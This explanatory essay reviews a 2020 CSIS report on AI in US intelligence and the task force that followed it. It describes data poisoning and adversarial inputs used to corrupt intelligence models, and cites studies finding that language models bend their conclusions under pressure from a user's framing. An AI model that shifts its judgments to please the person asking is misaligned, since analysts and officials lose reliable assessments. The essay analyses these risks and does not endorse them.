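# Brian Katz's "The Intelligence Edge": a 2020 report on AI and US intelligence

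## US intelligence and AI before the report, 2018 to early 2020

*The Intelligence Edge* is a short report on how artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies could help or harm US intelligence. Brian Katz, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst, wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, which published it on 17 April 2020. Katz meant it to set the questions for the CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force, a group of mostly former officials that was starting a year-long study of how US intelligence agencies could adopt new technology and keep their lead over rivals such as China and Russia.

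### The agencies and their work

The intelligence community is the group of US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The C4ISRNET article *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019) counted 17. The community's own guide, *How the IC Works*, now lists 18, including the Space Force.

The intelligence cycle is the standard model of how intelligence agencies work. Policymakers set out what they need to know. Agencies collect information, and officers process it by decoding messages, translating broadcasts and putting images and reports into a form that analysts can use. Analysts weigh the material, add context and write it up. The finished product goes to the officials who needed it, and their follow-up questions start the cycle again. The best-known product is the President's Daily Brief. Katz covers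 strategic intelligence, which is national-level intelligence for senior policymakers and security officials, rather than the tactical intelligence that a commander in the field needs immediately.

Officers sort sources into "collection disciplines". Katz works with four, and a 2009 memo for members of Congress, the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics*, gives a simple example of each:

- Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people. A US officer recruits a foreign scientist, who passes on secrets from a nuclear weapons laboratory.
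- Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from communications and from electronic emissions such as radar. The United States intercepts a telephone call between two foreign adversaries.
- Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) comes from imagery and maps. A satellite takes a high-resolution picture of a foreign military base.
- Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from public material. An analyst reads foreign newspapers to learn what people there think.

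The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community, gives a longer list of six disciplines in *What is Intelligence*. It counts imagery separately and adds "measurement and signature" intelligence, such as the chemical analysis of air samples. All-source analysis, which Katz used to do, combines reporting from every discipline.

### What AI meant in 2020

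The US government had no official definition of AI in late 2019, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). But ODNI printed working definitions at the back of its AI strategy, *The AIM Initiative* (2019).

That glossary defines machine learning as the effort to build systems that improve their own performance at a task. In practice, engineers usually gathered a large set of examples, called training data, had people label them, and let the system adjust itself until it could label new examples correctly. The result is called a model. A model trained on thousands of satellite pictures with the aircraft marked may be able to find aircraft in pictures nobody has looked at yet. Computer vision is the field that tries to identify objects in images and the relations between them. Natural language processing tries to interpret speech and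 text, which for the agencies mainly meant transcribing, translating and searching what they had intercepted. Cloud computing means storing data and running programs in large shared data centres, which users reach over a network, instead of on each office's own machines. A cloud offered the 17 agencies, which had separate systems, a common place to put data and enough computing power to train models on it.

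All of this was "narrow" AI, so a model that classified images could not translate a phone call. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Interim Report* (2019), judged machines far worse than people at using common sense or applying what they learned in one task to another, and chose to set aside general-purpose AI. Katz's report appeared more than two years before ChatGPT. An agency that wanted AI had to build or buy a separate tool for each job and then find labelled data for it, which is probably why so many pages in the documents of the period are about data.

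Katz starts from four converging trends. Networked sensors of many kinds were spreading, data was accumulating from both classified and public sources, algorithms were improving, particularly in computer vision and natural language processing, and computing power was growing exponentially. These trends reinforce each other because sensors produce the data that trains the algorithms, and greater computing power makes it practical to run the algorithms on everything the sensors pick up.

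Little of this was original to Katz. The Congressional Research Service had already traced the AI boom that began around 2010 to big data, better machine learning and more processing power. Katz added sensors, which matter a great deal to an intelligence agency because the government loses its exclusive hold on a source when anyone can buy the sensor. Susan Gordon, then the second-ranking official at ODNI, had made that point in a foreword to the AIM strategy, warning that the worldwide spread of sensing, communications, computing and machine analysis threatened to erode capabilities once unique to US intelligence.

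To show the scale of the problem, the strategy cites a forecast that annual web traffic would reach 3.3 zettabytes by 2021, up from 1.2 in 2016 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). It also cites a 2017 estimate by Robert Cardillo, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that the country would need more than eight million imagery analysts by 2037 at the current, accelerating pace of collection. Hiring that many was unrealistic, so the estimate supports the argument that people alone could not keep up, but it doesn't measure how much of the imagery would be worth examining.

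### The arguments Katz inherited

Some agencies were already using AI by 2018. Nextgov, in *3 Ways Intelligence Agencies Are Using AI* (2018), quoted La'Naia Jones, the intelligence community's deputy chief information officer, on an effort to find routine work that machines could take over from analysts and collectors. OODA Loop, a security news and analysis site, listed Jones's examples, all of which involved sorting and filtering material before anyone judged what it meant. The NSA was using AI to process human language better. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was sorting imagery and flagging possible targets for a person to review. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, was picking potentially relevant items out of large stores of data.

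On 16 January 2019, ODNI released a strategy for the whole intelligence community on this approach, which it called Augmenting Intelligence using Machines, or AIM. ODNI argued that data was growing exponentially while the workforce that had to interpret it was not, so machines would have to take over well-defined tasks and help people with the rest. Private investors had put between $26 billion and $39 billion into AI in 2016, far more than the agencies could spend. ODNI therefore wanted the agencies to adopt commercial tools where those existed and keep their own research money for problems that companies had little reason to solve, such as learning from a few examples or resisting deliberate attack.

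The plan had four stages. The agencies would start immediately on shared digital infrastructure and usable data. In the short term, they would adopt the best commercial and open-source narrow AI. In the medium term, they would develop systems that could relate different kinds of data, such as audio and video, and invest in "AI assurance", which means checking that a system performs reliably and withstands an adversary. In the long term, they would research "sense-making", or understanding a complicated situation from incomplete information. ODNI wanted a joint effort partly because the agencies were competing for the same few specialists, and partly because it regarded training data and finished models as common property.

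ODNI's strategy urges faster adoption but acknowledges that the technology could fail badly. A classifier trained on photographs taken from the ground may not recognise the same objects from above. Tiny changes to an image can fool a model, and fooling one takes much less effort than building one. Training data also becomes outdated as the world changes. Many models produced results without showing how they reached them, a problem that later discussions call explainability. ODNI conceded that there was very little theory to predict when machine learning systems would fail, or even whether they would work as expected, and called this unacceptable for any national security system. It proposed constant monitoring, more research and recurring human involvement.

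Joseph Gartin, a senior CIA official in charge of learning, wrote about the subject from an analyst's perspective. He had earlier run the staff that produces the President's Daily Brief. In *The Future of Analysis*, Gartin (2019) wrote that most analysis still came down to "read stuff, write stuff". The model dated back to Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, who imagined fine minds circulating essays and criticising one another's. Gartin admired Kent but thought the method had repeatedly proved inadequate. In a 1962 estimate, Kent's own office concluded that the Soviet Union would not put strategic weapons in Cuba. Later failures concerned the fall of the Shah, the Soviet collapse and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Gartin thought the weakness was relying on very smart and very similar people to read a lot of reports.

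The article then describes a Monday morning in 2030. An analyst who covers an invented country, Farlandia, checks in with a digital assistant. It tells her that the country has fallen into recession, that a prediction market now puts the chance of the prime minister dissolving parliament at 63 percent, up from 44 the week before, and that one of her key sources was a fabricator. It adds that her accuracy has dropped to 47 percent and that she is no longer eligible for a bonus. In this future, there are far fewer analysts, and they do the work that algorithms cannot. To prepare for it, Gartin wanted the CIA to treat data-driven analysis as ordinary analysis, to measure and reward accuracy, and to find out whether the structured techniques it taught its analysts improved their results.

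The scenario is fictional, and Gartin presented it as only one plausible future. To argue that such jobs were at risk, Gartin relied on a 2013 Oxford estimate that nearly half of American jobs could be automated within 20 years, but allowed that the estimate might be overwrought. The history of failed estimates is better evidence that analysis had a problem, though it doesn't show that a machine would have done better on Cuba, where little in the past pointed to what the Soviet leaders were about to do.

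The third influence was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that Congress created through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. In their interim report of November 2019, the commissioners shared ODNI's hopes for machines that sift data and spot patterns, but went further in explaining why so little had happened. Officials across defence and intelligence had told them that policy and process, rather than technical barriers, almost always caused the delays. In the commissioners' example, a team might write an application in two weeks, then wait more than six months for permission to share the data it needed, another six months to a year for permission to run the application on an existing network, and several more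 months for software updates.

The commission judged the intelligence agencies more favorably than the Pentagon on this point. It credited them with real coordination and support from senior leaders, and it considered the AIM strategy a clear path forward. But it doubted that departments and agencies had fully adopted what their leaders had announced, and it concluded that the United States was failing to turn its general strength in AI into specific security advantages. It also observed that intelligence had become a commercial product, since private companies sold tools that only governments used to have. In March 2020, the month before Katz's report, the commission sent Congress its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), which covered the AI workforce, hardware and 5G, cooperation with allies, and ethics.

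ODNI and Gartin differed on staffing. ODNI's glossary defines augmentation as a design with people at the centre, and its strategy focuses on making the existing workforce more effective, whereas Gartin expected the workforce to shrink. Katz quotes from both and from the commission, but his April 2020 report does not quite settle the question.

### Katz and the task force

Katz's background was in analysis rather than engineering. According to his CSIS biography, he spent ten years at the CIA as a military analyst and team leader, and also served as country director for Syria in the defense secretary's office. He joined CSIS in 2018. In early 2019 he published an article about Hezbollah and an eight-step guide for analysts who want policymakers to read their work. His interest in reaching policymakers carried over into the April 2020 report, which gives the delivery of intelligence as much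 attention as its collection. After leaving CSIS in 2021, Katz advised the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security until 2022, and then, in 2023, the under secretary for research and engineering. He has since returned to CSIS as an adjunct fellow.

CSIS (2020) announced the task force on 5 March 2020, with Katz as research director. It was to write an action plan for government and industry on using advanced technology to produce strategic intelligence. Katz's report came out six weeks after the announcement, too early to draw on much of the task force's research.

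The co-chairs were Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA and deputy national security adviser, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, who had once held Gordon's post at ODNI. CSIS introduced 11 of the 12 other members by a past government or military job. The twelfth was Amy Zegart, a scholar at Stanford. CSIS listed no members as working for a company that develops AI, though the task force later consulted such companies.

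The members included Cardillo, who had made the estimate of eight million analysts, and Jason Matheny, a former head of the community's advanced research agency who was also serving on the AI commission. The AIM strategy, the commission's reports and Katz's report agree on much, but their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because the people behind them overlapped and cited one another.

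Two of the task force's leaders soon had the chance to act on its ideas. Haines left at the end of July 2020, according to CSIS's page on the task force. She was sworn in as Director of National Intelligence on 21 January 2021, becoming the first woman to lead the intelligence community, according to its announcement, *Intelligence Community Welcomes DNI Haines*. Kathleen Hicks, the task force's senior adviser and the director of the CSIS programme where Katz worked, left in January 2021. She was Deputy Secretary of Defense from 9 February 2021 to 20 January 2025, according to the Department of War's biography, *Kathleen H. Hicks*. This made her second in command of the department that contains the NSA and the country's satellite intelligence agencies.

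## What the report said in April 2020

Katz's brief is a framework for the task force's study, with ideas to investigate. It contains no experiments or estimates and isn't evidence that any of the ideas works. Most of its claims are about what AI "could" do or "can help" with, and Katz cites other people's work in about 50 endnotes to support them. He also cautioned that the new tools were not "silver bullets" and would depend on a much wider base of technology and skilled people.

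Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and TRSS paid for the task force's work, including the brief. All four companies sold technology or services to the government, so they stood to gain if agencies bought more and did so faster. CSIS takes no policy positions and attributes the brief's views to Katz alone.

Katz gives one example of a question that a machine might help an analyst answer: "what is adversary X's strategy for Y?" He doesn't work through it, but it is a good test of the brief because adversaries rarely leave a written answer that others can find. Suppose X is a coastal state and Y is a group of islands it disputes with a neighbour.

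### Collection

Katz thought AI was particularly suited to the technical disciplines because satellites and antennas produce enormous amounts of data. Computer vision could sort imagery, and other software could process radar signals or transcribe and translate intercepted speech. These were the safest claims in the brief, since agencies were trying versions of this by 2018.

Katz made bolder suggestions about human sources. Algorithms might search public data to "spot and assess" people worth recruiting. Further analysis could assemble a target's "digital patterns-of-life", which would help an officer predict the target's movements and check their access to the secrets sought. Officers could use the same tools to look for security risks before and after recruitment.

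Katz doesn't discuss error rates, which matter a great deal here because good agents are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 foreign officials would make good agents, a tool that found 90 of them but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would also list about 5,000 unsuitable people. Fewer than 2 in every 100 names on its list would be worth an approach. Such a tool might still shorten the search, but an officer would have to do most of the assessing.

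In Katz's view, commercial and public sources would do some of the work of secret ones. He expected private satellite companies to offer much better imagery and even some signals collection. Agencies could then save their most advanced satellites for difficult targets and their few HUMINT officers for information that was truly secret.

In the islands example, a vision model could count landing craft in X's ports every time a satellite passed over. Language software could transcribe naval officers' calls, and a search of public records might identify a defence ministry official who knows the plan. Each step could go wrong. The model might miss camouflaged ships, or the translation might lose a speaker's sarcasm. X could also park ships where it wants the satellite to see them. Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether the fleet was preparing for an exercise, a bluff or an invasion.

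### Analysis

Katz's main idea about analysis is "strategic bandwidth", the time analysts would gain for hard questions if machines took over routine ones. All-source analysts were still writing daily summaries of crises and world events, often from public material. Katz thought software could gather the same material and write the summaries. Analysts could then concentrate on context, history and knowledge of their subject, where he expected them to keep an advantage.

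Katz also wanted better search. An analyst and a data scientist would work together on queries across every collection discipline, looking for patterns that don't appear in any single report. For the sample question, a search might connect a rise in fuel purchases at X's naval bases, cancelled leave for marines and a change in the wording of official speeches, which three specialists might otherwise have read separately.

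Whether those findings answer the question depends on what else could explain them. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) recommended setting out all the plausible hypotheses and asking how well each item of evidence fits each one. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well does not help an analyst choose between them. X's public denial that it wants a war is one such item, because X would issue it either way. Extra fuel may be little better, because an exercise also uses fuel. Using a machine to find 50 more such items would not make the answer clearer.

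Judging an adversary's intentions is a harder problem than search. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI as promising for summarising documents and predicting an adversary's moves, but lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that need human insight and empathy. People face the same limits as machines here. An adversary's leaders may not have decided what to do, in which case there is no hidden plan to find, or they may be about to blunder. Gartin recounts that Sherman Kent defended his office's failed estimate on Cuba by arguing that no process could be expected to predict exactly when an enemy would make a dramatically wrong decision.

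Katz also proposed that machines test analysts' judgments and take over some forecasting. Both proposals raise problems that take longer to explain, so this report discusses them after the rest of the brief.

### Delivery

The President's Daily Brief and similar products reach a small group of senior officials. Katz wanted cloud systems and AI to deliver intelligence to many more officials and tailor it to each one's needs. Software could help an official choose what goes into a daily "readbook", the folder of material prepared for them. Analysts in different places could share data, train and test models together, and send regular feedback to intelligence collectors.

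Katz also wanted the agencies to share intelligence more widely. Cloud systems with several levels of classification could let the agencies share more with policymakers, the military and the police. Software that strips out sensitive details could help them warn private companies about cyber threats to critical infrastructure, or social media platforms about disinformation. Allies could receive more intelligence and help produce it.

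In the islands case, a naval commander might receive the ship movements, a diplomat the assessment of what X would accept in negotiations, and an ally a version that conceals the source. But a commander who sees only the ship movements could miss the analyst's warning that they may be a bluff. Software that chooses a minister's reading according to current priorities could leave out the islands until the crisis has begun. A mistake in removing sensitive details could expose the official who supplied the plan. Katz presents customisation almost entirely as a benefit, though an intelligence service is useful partly because it tells officials about things they haven't asked about.

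### Rivals with the same tools

The second half of the brief is much gloomier. Katz expected China, Russia and other rivals to have a "structural advantage" because their governments could direct civilian technology into military and intelligence work. In China, this policy is called civil-military fusion. Katz cited a prediction by Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who had run Google's business in China, that the country's political culture would help it put new technology to use faster. He added that China's progress in 5G would help it distribute AI tools quickly. The concern is reasonable, but a government that can direct companies won't necessarily get good tools from them. Katz also extended the argument to Russia, which had no technology industry comparable to China's.

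US officers abroad would feel the effects first. Cameras, biometric checks and software that links them would make it much harder to meet an agent unnoticed, and Katz thought officers might have to abandon decades-old tradecraft, the methods they learn in training. Better cybersecurity and encryption, and eventually quantum computing, could also prevent the US from intercepting communications on foreign networks.

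Rivals could deceive the agencies as well as shut them out. Katz describes several methods that work at different points:

- A deepfake is a forged image, recording or report that aims to fool the analyst. Katz mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes while another tries to detect them, so that the fakes improve.
- An adversarial input aims to fool a finished model, as with the slightly altered images that ODNI had warned about.
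- Data poisoning happens earlier. An intruder plants false examples in the training data, so the model learns the wrong lesson and may, in Katz's example, mistake a friend for an enemy.

AI-assisted cyberattacks could give an intruder the access needed for poisoning, or could steal or destroy intelligence. Katz also expected disinformation on an unprecedented scale, which would confuse both policymakers and analysts.

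These threats apply to the sample question. If X knows that a US model counts its landing craft, X can try to hide them from the model, forge an order that suggests an exercise, or corrupt the examples from which the model learned what a landing craft looks like. One mistake in a shared model could spread to every analyst who relies on it.

### Obstacles inside the agencies

Katz's complaints about bureaucracy resemble those of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Agencies took years to buy technology that companies replaced within months. Katz accepted that long testing reflected real security needs, but thought it would prevent the agencies from adopting AI quickly. Contracts could also make it difficult to retrain a purchased model when the agency's needs changed.

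Data was the next obstacle. An all-source tool needs examples from every intelligence discipline, but agencies kept much of their data in separate systems and labelled it differently, sometimes even within one agency. Analysts therefore had to do much of the sorting that AI was meant to do for them. Agencies could hardly pay crowds of people online to label secret material, as commercial companies could with pictures, and they had reason to doubt outside data that China or Russia might have tampered with.

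Katz's last complaint concerns explainability. Analysts have to set out their evidence, assumptions and reasoning, so Katz called machine analysis "unusable" if they couldn't understand its logic and the conditions under which it was valid. That is too strong as a general rule, because if a model marks a ship in a photograph, an analyst can check the photograph. His argument is much more persuasive for the sample question. An analyst can't tell a president that X intends to seize the islands because a program produced a high score, since a photograph can't confirm an intention.

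### What would be left for the agencies to do

Katz thought the intelligence agencies would face a "fundamental, even existential" challenge if anyone could buy satellite images and good analysis of world events for a fraction of what the agencies cost, because it would be unclear why the country still needed them. The agencies would still collect real secrets, but hackers and leaks could ruin the expensive systems they used to do it. They would also have to justify their budgets to Congress and the public at a time of growing scepticism.

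The agencies' internal divisions might stop making sense too. A HUMINT officer might carry SIGINT tools, and a program that processes intercepts might also produce analysis. Katz asked whether officers who had spent a decade studying Arabic and the Middle East would now have to learn to code, but didn't answer. This part of the brief is probably the most interesting and certainly the most speculative. It has only two endnotes, and neither is for the claim that commercial competition could make whole intelligence organisations obsolete.

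### The central question and the working hypothesis

Katz ended by setting the task force a central question: what near-term opportunities are there to use advanced technology in producing strategic intelligence, and how can the agencies overcome the obstacles? The wording implies that worthwhile opportunities exist. He also asked narrower questions, including which technologies would matter most to each collection discipline, how analysts and machines should divide the work, what technical skills analysts need, and which investments the agencies should leave to companies.

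Part of Katz's working hypothesis was that emerging technology could greatly improve the collection, analysis and delivery of intelligence, but that this might require fundamental changes in people, processes and organisations. He warned against creating new agencies or looking for other "org chart" solutions, since reorganising doesn't in itself give analysts working tools. The warning is consistent with the complaints about data and procurement, but slightly at odds with the call for fundamental organisational change. Presumably Katz wanted existing offices to work differently.

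The second part of the hypothesis is that machine learning and commercial products will make some tasks and some staff unnecessary, while the skills of intelligence professionals will remain a distinct American advantage. Katz concluded that the agencies should invest in technology that supports what only they can do, which is to collect real secrets and produce analysis with context and a view of the future. The hypothesis would be hard to disprove as written, because he doesn't specify how many jobs would go, by when, or what result would show that the human advantage had disappeared.

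### When a machine agrees with the analyst

Katz suggested that analysts test their first judgments against "big data and machine-derived results". Agreement would strengthen a judgment, and analysts would re-examine the evidence if the results disagreed. But agreement only helps if the machine's evidence is independent of the analyst's.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst is 60% confident that X intends to seize the islands, which means odds of 3 to 2. A machine then finds independent support that is three times as likely to appear if the judgment is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds triple to 9 to 2, or about 82% confidence. But if the machine merely repeated reports the analyst had already read, its agreement would be equally likely whether the judgment was true or false, and the analyst should stay at 60%. An analyst who didn't know where the machine got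 its answer could easily report 82% when the evidence only supported 60%.

Intelligence scholars knew this problem well. *Recurrent Substance-Blind Combinations of Evidence* (2016), a chapter in a textbook on intelligence analysis, distinguishes redundant evidence from evidence that supports the same conclusion, and warns that human sources are often not independent of one another. Heuer had also pointed out that many related reports may give an analyst no more information than a single report.

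The agencies had made a serious mistake of this kind over Iraq. In their October 2002 estimate, they concluded that the country had biological weapons and mobile facilities connected with them, according to *Case Study*, a presidential commission's chapter on Iraq. Much of this rested on an informant codenamed Curveball, who was the source of almost 100 reports and was lying. The commission called the agencies' reliance on him the "primary reason" they misjudged the biological programme, according to the Los Angeles Times, in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Counting the reports by computer would have made the estimate look well supported, whereas a program that traced each one to its origin could have shown that one man was behind them.

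Katz's proposal allows for this kind of tracing. He wanted machines to have information about past judgments, the quality of sources and competing hypotheses. Gartin's imaginary digital assistant had nearly the same information when it warned its user about a fabricator. This seems more valuable than a second opinion, although a machine can warn an analyst about a bad source only if someone has recorded doubts about it.

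Consulting several AI models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had newer models from three companies judge which of two answers was better. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the usual formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), the three provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Better models don't solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

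None of these researchers used secret intelligence, and they compared machines with each other rather than with analysts. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models shared few errors with much weaker ones, with a correlation of 0.07. By analogy, a machine may be most useful as a check on an analyst when it works very differently and uses different evidence.

The way an analyst words a question can also affect a model's answer. If he asks it to confirm that X wants the islands, it may simply repeat his own view. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion.

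Katz's other point, about disagreement, is more convincing. If a machine analyzes the same reports and produces a different conclusion, the analyst learns that the reports allow more than one reading, which is useful to know even without new evidence.

### Forecasting and foresight

Katz thought machines could "supplement, aggregate, or substitute for analysts" in areas where the agencies had a mixed record, such as predictive analysis and long-range forecasting. But in the report's working hypothesis, he calls the "insight, context, and foresight" of intelligence professionals unrivalled. That is odd if their forecasting record is mixed enough to consider replacing them.

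One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish forecasting from foresight. Forecasting could mean putting a probability on a defined event, such as whether X will land troops on the islands by December. Foresight could mean noticing that the islands will matter, imagining how a crisis might develop, and explaining what the United States could do about it. A machine might be better at forecasting while people remain better at foresight. Katz never draws this distinction, though, and the two skills overlap, because someone who understands how a crisis might develop ought to make better forecasts about it.

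The evidence available to Katz gave more reason to doubt forecasting than to trust foresight. Gartin had cited *Expert Political Judgment*, psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on how poorly experts predicted political events, to show the limits of expertise and the need for structured forecasting tools. The intelligence community had one such tool, an internal prediction market. Katz offers no comparable evidence that analysts excel at foresight, which is also much harder to score than forecasting.

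Some people inside the CIA expected machines to go further. In *An Inevitable Future?*, an article first circulated internally in 2020, Galascione (2023) argued that Gartin had described only a step towards the future of analysis, and raised the possibility that human analysis would end. Katz's task force was more cautious in a later CSIS brief, *The Analytic Edge*, which said that AI could not reproduce all the complexities of strategic analysis.

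### What Katz left out

The brief does not mention privacy or civil liberties, and it discusses surveillance only as a danger to American officers abroad. Yet Katz proposed that American agencies search public data for possible agents and build detailed pictures of their daily lives, which would mean collecting information about many people who turn out to be of no interest. He also wanted easier sharing with law enforcement but did not discuss what limits should apply.

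Others in government did address the subject, at least briefly. In *The AIM Initiative*, ODNI promised to consult civil liberties and privacy staff when it wrote its AI policies. Later in 2020, it published ethics principles that committed the intelligence community to protecting privacy and civil liberties, being accountable for its use of AI and including human judgment where appropriate. Katz may have considered these matters outside the scope of a short brief, but they bear on its central question because the law can be, and sometimes should be, an obstacle to using a tool.

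Katz also doesn't consider AI systems that act against their users' intentions. In the brief, AI fails because a rival has deceived or corrupted it, it lacks good data, or analysts can't understand its results. That range of worries was reasonable for the narrow tools of 2020. An image classifier can mislabel a ship, but it can't do anything except classify images. The brief offers no guidance on how an agency should supervise a system that plans and acts on its own.

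## What the task force concluded by January 2021, and how its work was received

The task force divided its research into three phases of three months each, on collection, analysis and delivery. Katz wrote up the first two as briefs, in July and October 2020, and the third went straight into the final report. The final report kept much of the April 2020 report, some of it almost word for word. Katz had left open whether officers would have to learn to code. In January 2021, the task force recommended that every officer learn roughly what AI could do, that those who wanted further training receive it, and that data scientists work alongside the rest.

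### Sensors that choose where to look

In April, Katz had mostly discussed sorting material that the agencies already had. *The Collection Edge*, his July brief for CSIS, covered how they decide what to collect, including which satellite or antenna covers which target and when. Katz suggested that software could learn from analysts' past choices to forecast demand, pick the best sensor for each job and schedule it. Officials would still set national priorities centrally, but machines would make more of the decisions about individual targets. Sensors could also alert one another, which intelligence officers call "tip and cue". In the islands example, a receiver that picked up unusual radio traffic at X's naval base could prompt a satellite to photograph the harbour before any analyst asked.

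But a system that learns from past choices will tend to repeat them. If analysts rarely looked at X's fishing ports, the software would be unlikely to check them, and X could load its troops at one unnoticed. Katz also wanted software to learn what normal activity looks like and warn people when it changes, but that only works for places the sensors already cover.

The other new idea was to process data "at the edge", meaning on or near the sensor rather than in a distant data centre, so that an officer in hostile territory could get results almost immediately. In the final report, the task force added that a sensor might send back only what its model had flagged, which would save bandwidth and spare analysts much useless material. But if the sensor doesn't keep the rest, analysts can't go back to it when they learn that the model was flagging the wrong things.

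Katz also argued that AI forgeries would mean analysts could no longer assume an intercepted call had taken place. They had always had to ask whether a call was accurate or meant to mislead them, but they could usually assume it had happened. Forgeries would also complicate his suggestion that officers might recruit and run agents entirely online, because an officer who never meets an agent has to establish that the agent exists.

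### "What" for machines, "why" for people

*The Analytic Edge*, the second CSIS brief, published in October, contains the task force's clearest account of how analysts and machines should divide the work. Katz broke a policymaker's question into smaller ones: what is happening, why, with what impact, where it is heading and what it implies for the United States. He thought machines would be most useful for the "what" and could help measure the impact, while explaining motives was mainly a job for people. He thought machines might get better at judging where events were heading, but he expected explaining the implications for American policy to remain a human strength.

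In the islands case, software might report that X has moved 40 landing craft and that its neighbour has put its navy on alert. An analyst would explain that X's president faces a challenge from the army and wants to look strong, and would advise the White House on how X might react to an American patrol.

This is a sensible guide to where an agency should start, because there is plenty of data about ship movements and people can check the answers. It works less well as a permanent boundary. Even "X is preparing an invasion" contains a judgment about why the ships moved, though it sounds like a statement of what is happening. Katz himself went beyond the boundary when he suggested modelling foreign leaders' attributes to predict how they would respond to American policies. He also offered no test in which analysts explained motives better than a machine did. He argued that strategic analysis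 mixes method with intuition and is hard to define, and that AI would be of limited use for tasks that nobody could define digitally. This was fair for the tools of 2020, but it is a much weaker argument about a system that can learn a task from examples without a definition.

In August 2020 CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, promoted a *Foreign Affairs* article whose author expected machines to use intelligence and make decisions themselves, at a speed and complexity that human-driven intelligence could not match. If the author was right, the division between "what" and "why" would be temporary, though the article wasn't a reply to Katz.

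Most of the work Katz assigned to machines was work in which he expected private companies to match the agencies anyway. He told the agencies not to settle for being a slightly better "classified CNN".

### The final report and its recommendations

The task force published its conclusions in CSIS's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), which it presented on 14 January 2021, a week before Haines took office. It had three main findings:

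- The agencies could already use technology to improve their collection, analysis and delivery, without waiting for new inventions.
- The primary obstacle was the agencies' culture, not the technology.
- If the agencies failed to adapt, they would lose to adversaries and become irrelevant to American policy.

It also made 103 recommendations. The most prominent called on the incoming Director of National Intelligence and other leaders to:

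- launch an Intelligence Innovation Initiative and make the director's principal deputy responsible for it;
- create an Intelligence Innovation Board, where officials would meet technology executives, researchers and investors every quarter;
- set up a technology investment fund, with money available over several years, for tools specific to intelligence and for fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing;
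- double the number of posts for collecting intelligence on foreign science and technology by 2023, particularly at the CIA and NSA;
- commission a study of how to organise open-source intelligence, including whether it needed its own agency.

Only one of these five recommendations, the doubling of posts, has both a number and a deadline. Outsiders would struggle to check it because agencies rarely publish such figures. The task force didn't propose a size for the fund. Many of the other recommendations are for a review, a pilot or a strategy, which an agency could complete without changing how its analysts work.

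The task force couldn't agree on where to put the government's Open Source Center. It belonged to one directorate of the CIA, and every commissioner thought this was the wrong place for a service that all the agencies needed. They considered making it an independent agency or moving it to the State Department or ODNI. An independent agency would keep open-source work close to secret intelligence, but it would have to start almost from scratch and might still suffer from the agencies' preference for secrets. The State Department already relied on unclassified information, but the centre might then lose its influence on intelligence analysis. ODNI could serve all the agencies, but its job was to coordinate them rather than run a large operation. The commissioners therefore recommended the study and, in the meantime, a single official to lead open-source work.

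The task force's proposal for forecasting tournaments was one of its less prominent recommendations, but is probably the most useful for judging Katz's ideas. People, AI models and combinations of the two would compete, with one team using only open sources. The results could have provided evidence on how much human foresight contributed and how much secret information added to a forecast, questions Katz had answered mostly by assertion. The task force also reported that the intelligence community's internal prediction market had been more accurate than traditional analysis in direct comparisons. It wanted most major judgments by the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's long-range assessments, to include a forecast from that market.

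### What changed after April 2020

In April, Katz described slow procurement, scattered data and opaque models as the main internal obstacles. By October he thought analysts themselves might be the greatest barrier. In January the task force put culture first among the obstacles, and reported that several people had told it the intelligence community "does not have a technology problem; it has a culture problem".

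"Culture" is a broad term here, and some of what it covers is better described as incentives. Managers often moved on after two or three years, so a manager who bought a new system might take the blame for its early failures and leave before it became useful. Katz also acknowledged in October that analysts might ignore a tool because it saved too little time to be worth learning, which would be a reasonable decision about a poor tool. The final report also has a long section on technical problems, including unlabelled data, incompatible systems and isolated networks. The finding is persuasive if it means that useful products were already on sale, but it doesn't show that those products would have worked on the agencies' data if staff had been more willing.

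The task force also came to criticise the intelligence cycle, which Katz had used to organise the April report. It objected that the cycle leads officers to collect new information when the answer may already be in an agency's files or available from public and commercial sources. It also thought the cycle's fixed steps encouraged linear thinking. Under its revised version, an agency asked about the islands would search its old intercepts and buy commercial images before redirecting a spy satellite, and would concentrate secret collection on what X's leaders intended. The correction is useful but fairly modest, and the final report still has separate chapters on collection, analysis and distribution.

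A short section on ethics and governance addressed privacy and civil liberties, which were absent from the April report. The task force warned that broad searches of public data could break rules protecting information about Americans, since those rules were written for narrower searches. It asked ODNI's civil liberties office to find ways for agencies to use such data while respecting people's rights, and to identify rules that needed updating. Other recommendations covered explaining AI results and documenting bias. The task force also warned that agencies in a hurry might forget to ask why they needed AI for a task. The section contains only four of the 103 recommendations, however, and its privacy proposal is mainly about enabling access to data.

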